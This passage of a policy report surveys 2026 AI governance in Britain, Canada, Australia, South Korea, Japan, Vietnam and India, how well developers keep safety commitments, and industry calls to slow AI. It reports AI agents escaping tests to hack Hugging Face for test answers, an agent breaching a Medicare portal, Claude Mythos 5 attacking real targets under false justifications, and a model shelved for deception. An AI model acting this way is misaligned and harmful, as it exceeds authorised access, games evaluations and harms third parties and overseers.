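Britain, Canada and Australia have no general AI statute and rely on voluntary testing, guidance and older laws. South Korea, Japan and Vietnam have passed national AI laws, and India has published guidelines instead. Unlike Washington and Beijing, these governments mostly want to influence companies based abroad. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee of Britain's House of Commons, points out that firms based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, open and closed, outside British jurisdiction.

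### Britain's testers

The British government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. AISI tests models for dangerous abilities, studies how well their safeguards work, and publishes research. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament that it has more than 100 technical specialists (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). AISI is not a regulator, so it cannot demand access to a model, order a developer to fix one, or delay a release. It sees models early only because companies agree to show them.

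Companies have had good reasons to agree, since skilled outsiders look for weaknesses in their models free of charge, before criminals do. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through tests before release. Several other countries' institutes and independent testers also use Inspect, AISI's free evaluation software, so AISI influences how people test models even when it has no access to them itself.

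AISI publishes results on what models can do and how they behave. In December 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network. They took five hours, according to Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*. AISI's own account, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, adds that the network had no active defenders, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A real company with a good security team would be harder to break into.

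The results on behaviour come from a July 2026 test in which AISI asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI left the model's internet access on, as it routinely did then. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In one run, the model tried to attack real people through the software they relied on.

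In AISI's study of the incident, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation. They found that the model often gave invalid reasons for thinking that its targets were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results. The finding matters for testing standards because a developer might otherwise dismiss bad behaviour in a test on the grounds that the model thought nothing was real. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence of failure anyway.

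AISI published all this even though it embarrassed both a developer and AISI itself. That is a good sign, because a tester that depends on goodwill has some reason to soften its findings. AISI has since stopped leaving internet access on by default.

### How AISI lost its early access, and got it back

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, to approved partners only. It had not given AISI the model to test beforehand, though it had given access to similar American organisations, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). This was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Within the month Anthropic declined to submit a second model, and *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that OpenAI might hold one back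 too.

Part of the explanation was a White House request, reported by Politico on 24 September, that the companies keep new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Mythos 5.1 had come out more than three weeks before that report, so the request may not explain that first decision. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI got its access back after 17 days. On 12 October Narayan told Parliament that British officials had worked with the companies and the US government to keep AISI's access, and that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

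Britain lost access because another government, with more influence over the companies, wanted to go first. Britain had broken no agreement and passed no law that could have provoked them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI should depend less on testing models before release. They want it to help British testing firms become trusted providers and to research ways to verify developers' claims about their models. Both would be useful, but neither would let the government find out what a new model can do before the public has it.

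### The AI bill that has not come

In January 2025 the British government agreed with a Commons committee that the country needed AI legislation. It promised to consult "shortly" on binding rules for companies developing the most powerful models, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). By July it seemed less committed to legislating. When asked whether the AI Security Institute would get statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark answered that the government wanted existing regulators to deal with most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025).

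Regulating AI at the point of use suits a tool that reads X-rays, since a medical regulator knows what can go wrong with one. It works less well for a general model used in thousands of products, because each regulator sees only its own sector's products and none is responsible for the model. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found the law "patchy and confused", with no single body to co-ordinate it. The committee also objected that the law lets large developers pass liability to the businesses that use their models, even though those businesses are often less able to prevent harm.

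In November 2026 Britain still had no legislation on frontier AI, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps. Officials have no legal right to see a model, make a developer report an incident or stop a release. Nobody has defined how much risk is acceptable, and companies don't need independent verification of their safety claims. Controls on training and internal use are insufficient, and the committee wants stronger safeguards for open models. The remaining gaps concern safety evidence before release, liability, and protection for whistleblowers. The EU's AI Act covers several of these gaps, at least in part, so in the EU, a larger market, developers already have to do some of what the committee is asking for.

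Other members of Parliament have asked the government to do more, and sooner. Peers want emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems, according to *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (Kelly, 2026). In a June House of Lords debate on an AI regulation bill, one peer quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, as calling the government's approach "chronically insufficient" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

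Ministers have instead tried to use a bill on another subject, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects essential services such as hospitals, energy and drinking water. On 19 October 2026 the government tabled an amendment on AI, which it said would help show how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent more of them. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that further regulations and a consultation with industry would follow.

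In the opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026), Elle Smith reads the amendment much more broadly. She writes that if an energy company or data centre used a model, the model and its developer could count as a critical supplier. The government could then inspect the developer, test its model or require the developer to test it, and impose sanctions if the developer refused, wherever it was based. She objects that the government introduced so large a power at the last substantial stage for amendments, which left Parliament little time to examine it. Even people who want the power could reasonably object to this. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), and the bill was still before Parliament at the end of that month.

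This amendment is hard to reconcile with what the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC on 6 December. He rejected a legal duty to have frontier models independently tested before release, because Britain might lose access to them. The difference may be scope, since the cyber bill would apply to models that essential services depend on, and ministers could decide later how much to ask of their developers, whereas a general testing duty would cover every frontier release from the start. But a company that objected to compulsory British testing would presumably object to both. The inconsistency looks like an example of what Breese (2026) had reported in October in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, that the government was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go.

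Britain tests frontier models, but the testing does not bind the companies that make them. The government says it has left it that way because it fears losing access. Narayan said in the Cabinet Office press release *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that ministers "will legislate wherever necessary". He also told developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks, but he cannot currently require them to comply.

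### Canada and Australia

Canada tried to legislate on AI before almost any other country. Its government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release, as part of a larger privacy bill. The Act would have created duties for "high-impact" systems but left regulators to define those systems later, and critics complained that Parliament was voting on a law with its main contents missing. In late 2023 the government proposed amendments to cover general-purpose systems. The most serious offences would have carried fines of up to 5% of worldwide revenue, a higher percentage than the EU can fine providers of general-purpose models.

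Canada's bill died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. In its place, Canada has a voluntary code for developers and managers of advanced generative AI, published in September 2023, and an AI safety institute, launched in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. Companies that sign the code promise to assess risks, test their systems and monitor them after release. The code covers frontier models if their developers sign it, but it is not legally binding. Evan Solomon, who became Canada's first AI minister in May 2025, justified the lighter approach by saying the country should put less emphasis on warnings and regulation so that its economy could benefit from AI.

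In September 2024 the Australian government proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk uses of AI and for general-purpose models. They included risk management, testing before deployment, record-keeping and human oversight. In its National AI Plan of December 2025, the government dropped the idea of a separate set of rules for AI. Under the plan, existing laws such as those on consumer protection and privacy apply to AI, and regulators deal with it in their own sectors. A new AI Safety Institute, with about A$30 million in funding, advises the regulators and tests models.

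Australia's plan does not bind developers, and it affects frontier models only through the institute's work and existing law. The government argued that Australia should build on the laws it already had and avoid discouraging investment. Less than a year later, by November 2026, ministers were planning stricter rules after an OpenAI agent broke into a Medicare data portal, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Ministers could start from the 2024 guardrails, which include testing and cover general-purpose models, but they would still need a regulator that could enforce the rules against a company in San Francisco.

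### South Korea's law on frontier models

South Korea's AI Basic Act is the closest of these laws to the American and European rules on frontier models. The National Assembly passed it in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Much of the Act promotes the industry by supporting data centres, training data and research. It also requires companies to tell users when they are dealing with generative AI, and imposes duties on "high-impact" uses in fields such as health care, energy and hiring.

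The safety duties in Korea's Act apply to models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, a threshold the government set in the implementing decree. California and New York use the same number, but in Korea a model must also use the most advanced technology and pose a broad and serious risk to life, safety or basic rights. Around the time the Act took effect, officials said that no existing model met all the conditions. The extra conditions make the threshold more of a first filter, as Heim and Koessler recommended, but a company can dispute them much more easily than it can dispute the number of operations.

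The developer of a covered model has to do three things:

- identify, assess and reduce the model's risks throughout its life cycle;
- set up a system to monitor safety incidents and respond to them;
- submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

A large foreign developer with no office in South Korea must appoint a local representative to handle these submissions. Without one, officials would have nobody in the country to send an order to.

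The highest fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), around one-fiftieth of California's maximum. If a company neglects the safety duties, the ministry first orders it to correct the fault, and can fine it only if it ignores the order. The government also promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines, so none is due before late January 2027.

The Act binds developers and is written to cover frontier models. The government argues that public trust will help South Korea become one of the world's top three AI powers. Because the fines are so small, the Act's main practical value is probably that a ministry will learn something about the models South Koreans use from risk assessments, provided that developers submit them.

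### Japan's law without penalties

Japan's AI Promotion Act, which took full effect in September 2025, imposes no fines and prohibits no uses of AI. It sets up an AI Strategy Headquarters in the cabinet, under the prime minister, which draws up a national plan for AI. The government also writes guidelines in line with international norms. Companies that develop or use AI have a duty to cooperate with the government's measures, but the Act sets no penalty for failing to do so.

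The law's force comes from an article that requires the government to investigate cases in which AI has infringed people's rights, and to give companies guidance and advice based on its findings. If a chatbot produces defamatory material, for example, officials can ask the developer what went wrong, tell it what they expect, and make the case public. If the conduct also violates an older law, such as the one on personal information or copyright, that law's penalties apply. In January 2026 the Cabinet Office similarly pressed X to improve the safeguards on its chatbot Grok, after users had made sexualised images of real people.

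Informal guidance can work on a company that wants good relations with the Japanese government. Japanese firms are used to receiving it from ministries, and many follow it without an order. A foreign laboratory with few staff in Tokyo has less to lose by ignoring it. The method also depends on harm that somebody can see and investigate, so it is poorly suited to a model that has become dangerous while still inside a developer's own computers.

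Japan's Act covers all AI, including frontier models. It binds companies in principle but has no penalty. The government kept the rules light because it believed heavier ones would hold back a country that already lagged in developing and using AI. Ministers say they want Japan to be the easiest place in the world to do both.

### Vietnam, and Brazil's unfinished bill

Vietnam's National Assembly passed an AI law in December 2025 that took effect on 1 March 2026. It sorts AI systems into high, medium and low risk, much as the EU does for products. Suppliers classify their own systems and notify the Ministry of Science and Technology if the risk is medium or high. They must also meet stricter requirements for high-risk systems before anyone uses them. Systems already in use got at least a year to comply. The law also binds foreign suppliers. It has no compute threshold and applies to frontier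 models mainly through the systems that companies build with them. The government says it aims to control risks while building a domestic AI industry that depends less on others.

In December 2024, Brazil's Senate approved an AI bill with risk categories and penalties. The Chamber of Deputies also had to approve the bill but had not voted on it by the end of 2025.

### India's guidelines

India published its AI Governance Guidelines in November 2025 and decided against a separate AI law for the time being. The guidelines' seven principles include "innovation over restraint". They propose voluntary commitments by industry, a national database of AI incidents, and a governance group that brings ministries and regulators together. India's AI safety institute would advise on testing and standards.

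The argument for this is that existing Indian law already covers much of the harm. Someone who uses AI for fraud commits fraud, and a company that misuses personal data breaks the data protection act. Where the government has seen a gap, it has written a specific rule, as in February 2026, when it made online platforms label AI-generated content. This approach is quicker than passing a general statute and easier to correct, a quality Collingridge valued. But fraud and data laws don't address whether a developer should test a model for the ability to write malware, and an incident database that depends on voluntary reports will miss the incidents that companies would rather hide.

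The guidelines are voluntary and address developers of all kinds, including those of frontier models. The government says it chose not to make them binding because it wants to spread AI's benefits through a large developing economy without burdening the companies that would deliver them.

### Why not legislate first?

In the BBC interview that Constantin reports, Reynolds said that no single country could pass a law on frontier models alone, and that having rules but nobody to regulate is as bad as having all the players and no rules. The British government would rather use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek common standards before legislating at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

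Governments have other reasons to wait. A country that copies a tested American or European rule avoids the risk of inventing a bad one. Few governments have enough people who could evaluate a frontier model, so a legal right to inspect one might be of little use to them. Governments also worry about retaliation. Canada withdrew its digital services tax in 2025 after Trump broke off trade talks over it, and that experience will make it more cautious about regulating the same companies' AI.

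Britain had already lost access once, in September, when it had no AI law, which weakens Reynolds's argument. Leaving the companies unregulated did not protect AISI from a request by the White House. But British officials recovered the access by talking to the companies and to Washington, and those talks might have gone worse if Britain had recently threatened the companies with penalties. Officials do fear this, according to a *Guardian* report that Constantin cites. That is a fair reason to time a law carefully, but it doesn't show that a law would make Britain lose access to the models.

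The best figures on delayed and withheld models come from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and Smith uses them to argue against the cyber amendment. Compared with the United States, developers delayed or withheld about 7% of model releases in Britain, which has no frontier AI law, and 11% in the EU, which has the strictest one. The AI Act can't be responsible for the first 7%. If it caused the whole of the difference, which is doubtful because the EU also has demanding rules on data and competition, it would have affected four releases in 100. That would do some harm, particularly if one of the four is a model that hospitals need to find holes in their software, but much less than being cut off would.

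### What access to a market can buy

Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, replies to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Countries do this with imported cars and medicines, even without domestic manufacturers. To sell in Britain, a developer would have to hand over its test results or let AISI examine the model.

How well this works depends on how much the country's sales are worth to the developer compared with what the country asks for. The EU can ask for a lot because its market is so large. India has an enormous number of users, and OpenAI's chief executive has called it the company's second-largest market, but many Indian users pay little or nothing, so losing them would reduce revenue less than their number might imply. A medium-sized country does best if it asks for something the developer already has. A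 company that has written a safety plan for California and a model report for Brussels could send both to London or Canberra with almost no extra work, so it would have little reason to abandon a national market over such a request. It would have more reason to leave if Britain required a separate test with its own methods and a three-month wait.

A government can also make a narrower threat, such as barring a developer's model from hospitals or power stations until someone has tested it. Ordinary users would keep their chatbots, and the developer would lose only some contracts. Because carrying out this threat would harm the country less, companies have more reason to believe it. On Smith's reading, the cyber amendment would give British ministers a power of this kind.

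Controlling market access has less effect on open models, because anyone can download them from abroad, and the committee notes that Chinese developers are releasing more of them. It has almost no effect on internal use. If a company keeps its best model for its own research, Britain, Korea and Australia have no product to refuse, so they cannot use their markets to slow development as they might to delay a release. Britain is a partial exception because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and does some of its research there. Parliament could regulate that work directly, so "no one to regulate" is an overstatement. But Google also has laboratories in California and could move the work there.

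## Do developers keep to the standards, and who acts when they do not?

Developers keep some of their promises, but most published scores of how well they do so are low, and outsiders often can't tell whether a company has kept a promise. When OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' computers in 2026, neither California's frontier law nor any Australian AI law obliged the company to report the break-ins. Officials turned to older laws, and by early December no authority had imposed a penalty.

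### How researchers score the promises

Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House on matters such as red-teaming, security and public reporting. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. A company earned a point only if it had published enough evidence by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

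Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the files that hold a trained model's parameters. They averaged 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. A zero doesn't prove that a company broke its commitment, because only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish what they did. Any company may also have good reason not to publish how it guards against theft, and some of the 16 hardly develop models.

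At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, twenty companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Eight of them, including all three Chinese signatories, had not done so by late 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks that companies had published after the summit against 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the criteria are harsh for a young industry. But a company could have scored 54%, three times the median, just by copying the best practice of its peers on every criterion.

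Vague wording is a large part of the problem. Many companies wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate", and did not make clear who would decide. It is almost impossible to show that a company has broken a promise to consider something. The wording also matters legally, because SB 53 lets California fine a developer for violating its own framework. In February 2026 a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken SB 53 with its model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it had complied, and the state attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

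Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of frameworks and checked each material change against the company's account of the revision. The accounts clearly identified about 36% of the changes, mentioned 34% vaguely and left out 30%. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment, and companies were less likely to announce those clearly than changes that strengthened one.

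The three-quarters figure may be somewhat high, because Zhu counted a commitment as weakened if it became stronger in one respect and weaker in another. AI models also did most of the coding, and no second person independently repeated the coding. Even so, the finding is worrying for a law like SB 53, since a company that weakens its framework also weakens the standard the state can hold it to. California requires companies to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change. Zhu would also require them to list every change, which seems an easy improvement.

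The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has newer scores from seven experts, who graded nine companies using 37 indicators that include the Seoul commitments and the EU's Code of Practice. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F. The institute also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do.

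Nobody seems to have scored compliance with the EU Code in similar detail. Signatories send their frameworks and model reports to the AI Office, so outsiders see only part of the evidence. Mistral signed the Code but came last in the index, which suggests that signing is weak evidence of a company's wider safety work.

### What the scores miss

These scores are based mostly on what companies choose to disclose, so a company can score higher or lower than its actual practices deserve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outside assessments of whether developers follow their frameworks remain limited, partly because there are no standardised external audits.

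The Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, based on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026, citing its broad set of evaluations and its work with external testers. Within seven weeks of that date, OpenAI's agents had broken into an Australian government portal and, during one of the company's own evaluations, into Hugging Face.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of unreleased models when the agents running on them escaped the test environment and reached the internet. They attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, essentially to steal the answers to the test. About 1,200 agents found a message board they could use to coordinate, and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local. OpenAI had told the models to hack but, as KQED points out, not to break into another company's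 servers.

Hugging Face stopped the attack without knowing who was responsible. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, it said it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. OpenAI identified itself five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The authorities therefore knew about the attack before they knew whose agents had carried it out. People familiar with the investigation told iTnews that OpenAI noticed the attack only well after the FBI had heard about it.

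On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the California governor's emergency office told a state hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, according to Mission Local. This fits the law's narrow definition of an incident. In Europe, the AI Act exempts research before release, which left the Commission's authority in doubt.

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, used older state law instead. He opened an investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI around the start of October, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. He sued on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and a provision for ending public nuisances. Bonta alleges that OpenAI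 assured the public that its experiments were strictly controlled and constantly overseen, but ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had already escaped. The Pennsylvania Attorney General announced that a coalition of 15 states has separately demanded answers from the company.

Bonta can win without proving a breach of SB 53 if he persuades a court that the testing was an unfair business practice or created a nuisance, or that OpenAI misled people about it. OpenAI's technical report on the incident helps him somewhat, because it concludes that the guardrails on the company's released products would have detected the attack as unsafe. OpenAI can fairly reply that evaluators need to remove some safeguards to measure what a model can do, as Britain's AISI does. That would explain why the models didn't refuse to hack, but not why they could reach the internet or why nobody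 stopped them for two and a half days.

The court had not ruled by early December. Bonta wants civil penalties and an order requiring OpenAI to change its practices. The company has already promised some changes, including more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring of its models' written reasoning (*‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*, 2026).

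### The breach of the Medicare portal

The Australian breach happened first but came to light later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. On 19 June an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After it failed to get non-public data from one government institute, it hacked into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or other personal information.

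OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. The company did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, at least 29 days later and 83 days after the breach, and it used an email address meant for tips from the public. Services Australia, the agency responsible, opened the email the next afternoon, but the news took nine days from the email's arrival to reach the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute. The government therefore caused some of the delay, though much less than OpenAI did.

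Australia had no AI law that required a report. Privacy law also applies poorly if the agent saw no personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). A prosecutor would probably have to address intent, since nobody at OpenAI seems to have told the agent to break in.

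The consequences so far have been political. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to members of parliament and described new internal controls. The government also set up a taskforce, and the breach strengthened its case for an AI safety law in 2027.

A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. Under a five-day limit like the EU Code's for serious cybersecurity breaches, counted from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to tell Australia by 17 August. But OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to find the breach in its own records, and a deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened that time. Such a deadline may even give companies a reason to look less carefully, unless the law also requires monitoring.

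### The FTC and consumer law

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has become the main federal body investigating these incidents. Walker (2026) reported its inquiry on 30 September in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*. Two weeks later, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena, as Axios first reported.

Each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The FTC also plans to send demands to outside AI organisations and to make executives testify.

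The FTC has no AI safety statute to enforce, so it relies on a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices that Congress passed in 1938. A company's marketing is deceptive under this law if it misleads consumers about something important to them, such as how safely the company tests its models. Unfairness is harder to show, because the FTC would need to find a substantial injury to consumers that they could not reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits did not outweigh. The direct victim in July was another company.

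The FTC can take this approach now, without waiting for Congress. But it generally can't fine a company for a first violation of the 1938 ban. It usually obtains an order and seeks penalties if the company breaks it. A law against deception also does little about a company that makes no promises. If companies face lawsuits mainly over specific safety claims, their lawyers will advise them to make fewer such claims. Zhu's findings suggest that developers were already weakening their commitments.

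### Is self-policing enough?

September's Joint Commitment assumes that developers can largely police themselves. Some evidence supports this. OpenAI found the Medicare breach through its own review and reported it to a government that had not noticed it. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI disclosing the Hugging Face incident, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

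OpenAI has also held back its own work. Fortune (2026) reports that in August the company said a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold for hacking ability, and that it had paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security controls. In September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. Shelving a finished model is expensive, and no federal statute required it. The August pause applied to internal use, which most governments' rules barely cover.

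But OpenAI kept quiet about another incident, earlier in 2026, in which a swarm of its agents hijacked a German wiki site. The company confirmed this only after Reuters reported it, and employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks, according to Nolan (2026). In the Hugging Face case, the victim caught the attack and OpenAI did not. These cases make it hard to argue that self-policing is enough. Companies' own checks find problems that nobody else would, but the companies decide how hard to look and when to tell the people affected.

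Voluntary disclosure also puts honest developers at a disadvantage. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that media backlash from reporting incidents could lead developers to obscure safety information. A company that discloses an escape may now also face subpoenas and a lawsuit, while a rival that stays silent may face no consequences. A legal duty to report would reduce this disadvantage by applying to both, which may be one reason OpenAI now wants California to strengthen SB 53.

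## How did governments answer the 2026 calls to slow down?

Over the summer of 2026, leaders and employees of the largest AI companies asked governments to help them slow down. President Trump rejected the most detailed request within a day, and China's Foreign Ministry called the American companies' proposal "fearmongering". The European Union and Britain already did some of what the companies wanted, but neither had a rule limiting the pace of development. No national government seems to have endorsed a slowdown.

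### The July letter

Campaigners had made a similar request in March 2023, when an open letter from the Future of Life Institute called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter also called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop, but no government imposed one.

The 2026 calls to slow down came from inside the industry. On 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call for a globally coordinated "pause" mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The company said Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code, and warned that AI might be close to building its own successors without meaningful human oversight.

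On 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, 1,134 employees of AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter as companies. Nearly a quarter of the first day's signatories, 267 people, kept their names off the public list, which was copied that evening (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). The total passed 1,200 the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

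The signatories of the open letter quoted at length in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and political tools for slowing AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They argued that recursive self-improvement might speed up progress until people can no longer understand or control the results, so society may need "the option to buy time". They added that competition discourages every company and country from slowing alone, and that nobody has the tools to slow all of them together.

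The letter's central request was to prepare for a conditional limit, but it names neither the condition that would trigger the limit nor an official who would declare that the condition had been met. That omission probably made the letter easier to sign for people who disagree about how close the danger is. Collingridge favoured this kind of preparation.

The pre-release framework that US agencies finished a few days later did not provide these tools. The signatories had mentioned monitoring releases only as work to build on, and officials who see only finished models can't tell how fast automated research is moving inside a company.

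The clearest support from elected officials came from US state legislators. On 4 September, the lead lawmakers behind what they called the three strongest state laws on frontier AI wrote to the developers and urged them to work together (New York State Assembly, 2026). They said coordinated efforts to pace development were "likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing" a catastrophe. They wrote as individual legislators, and their letter did not commit any state to a limit.

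### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), went further than the July letter because he wanted the slowdown to begin. Under his proposal, companies would take "adequate time" to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He wrote that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress.

Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the start of summer, mainly through recursive self-improvement. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He accepted that the attack hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. But he worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents, no better behaved than OpenAI's, might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars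 in damage.

Amodei also said he had seen little sense in the earlier calls for a pause because the models of 2023 could not deceive people or act on their own to any serious extent, so researchers would have learned little by studying them for longer. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he thought "even an extra year or two" of such work could greatly reduce the danger.

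His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order.

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of its own employees. They check training methods as well as finished models, and report incidents. Constantin adds that they would have desks, badges and company laptops, and would be free to publish what they found. Amodei's precedent is banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once, whatever its rivals did.
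2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments, mainly China's, and take seriously the difficulty of checking that everyone complies. In a sequel two months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, paired this step with "holding the line on export controls", which restrict China's access to advanced chips.

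Companies need the government's help for the second step because of antitrust law. The Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If Anthropic and OpenAI agreed that neither would release a better model before June, their customers would wait longer and have fewer choices, much as they would if two manufacturers agreed to cut production. An agreement to use the same safety test would be much easier to defend. According to Constantin, Amodei asked Washington either to mediate conversations between companies or to permit them narrowly. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it doesn't intend to sue over a plan, but customers and state attorneys general could still sue, so full protection would take an act of Congress.

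Amodei's biggest competitors supported him. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, lists Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among his supporters, and says Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella also indicated agreement. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, disagreed and has called the risks overblown.

### What Washington said

Trump first answered on 13 September, when a reporter at his golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, asked whether the industry should slow down or be regulated. As ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports, he said that "we can put guardrails" on AI, but gave no details and blamed unnamed "negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen". He said the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins".

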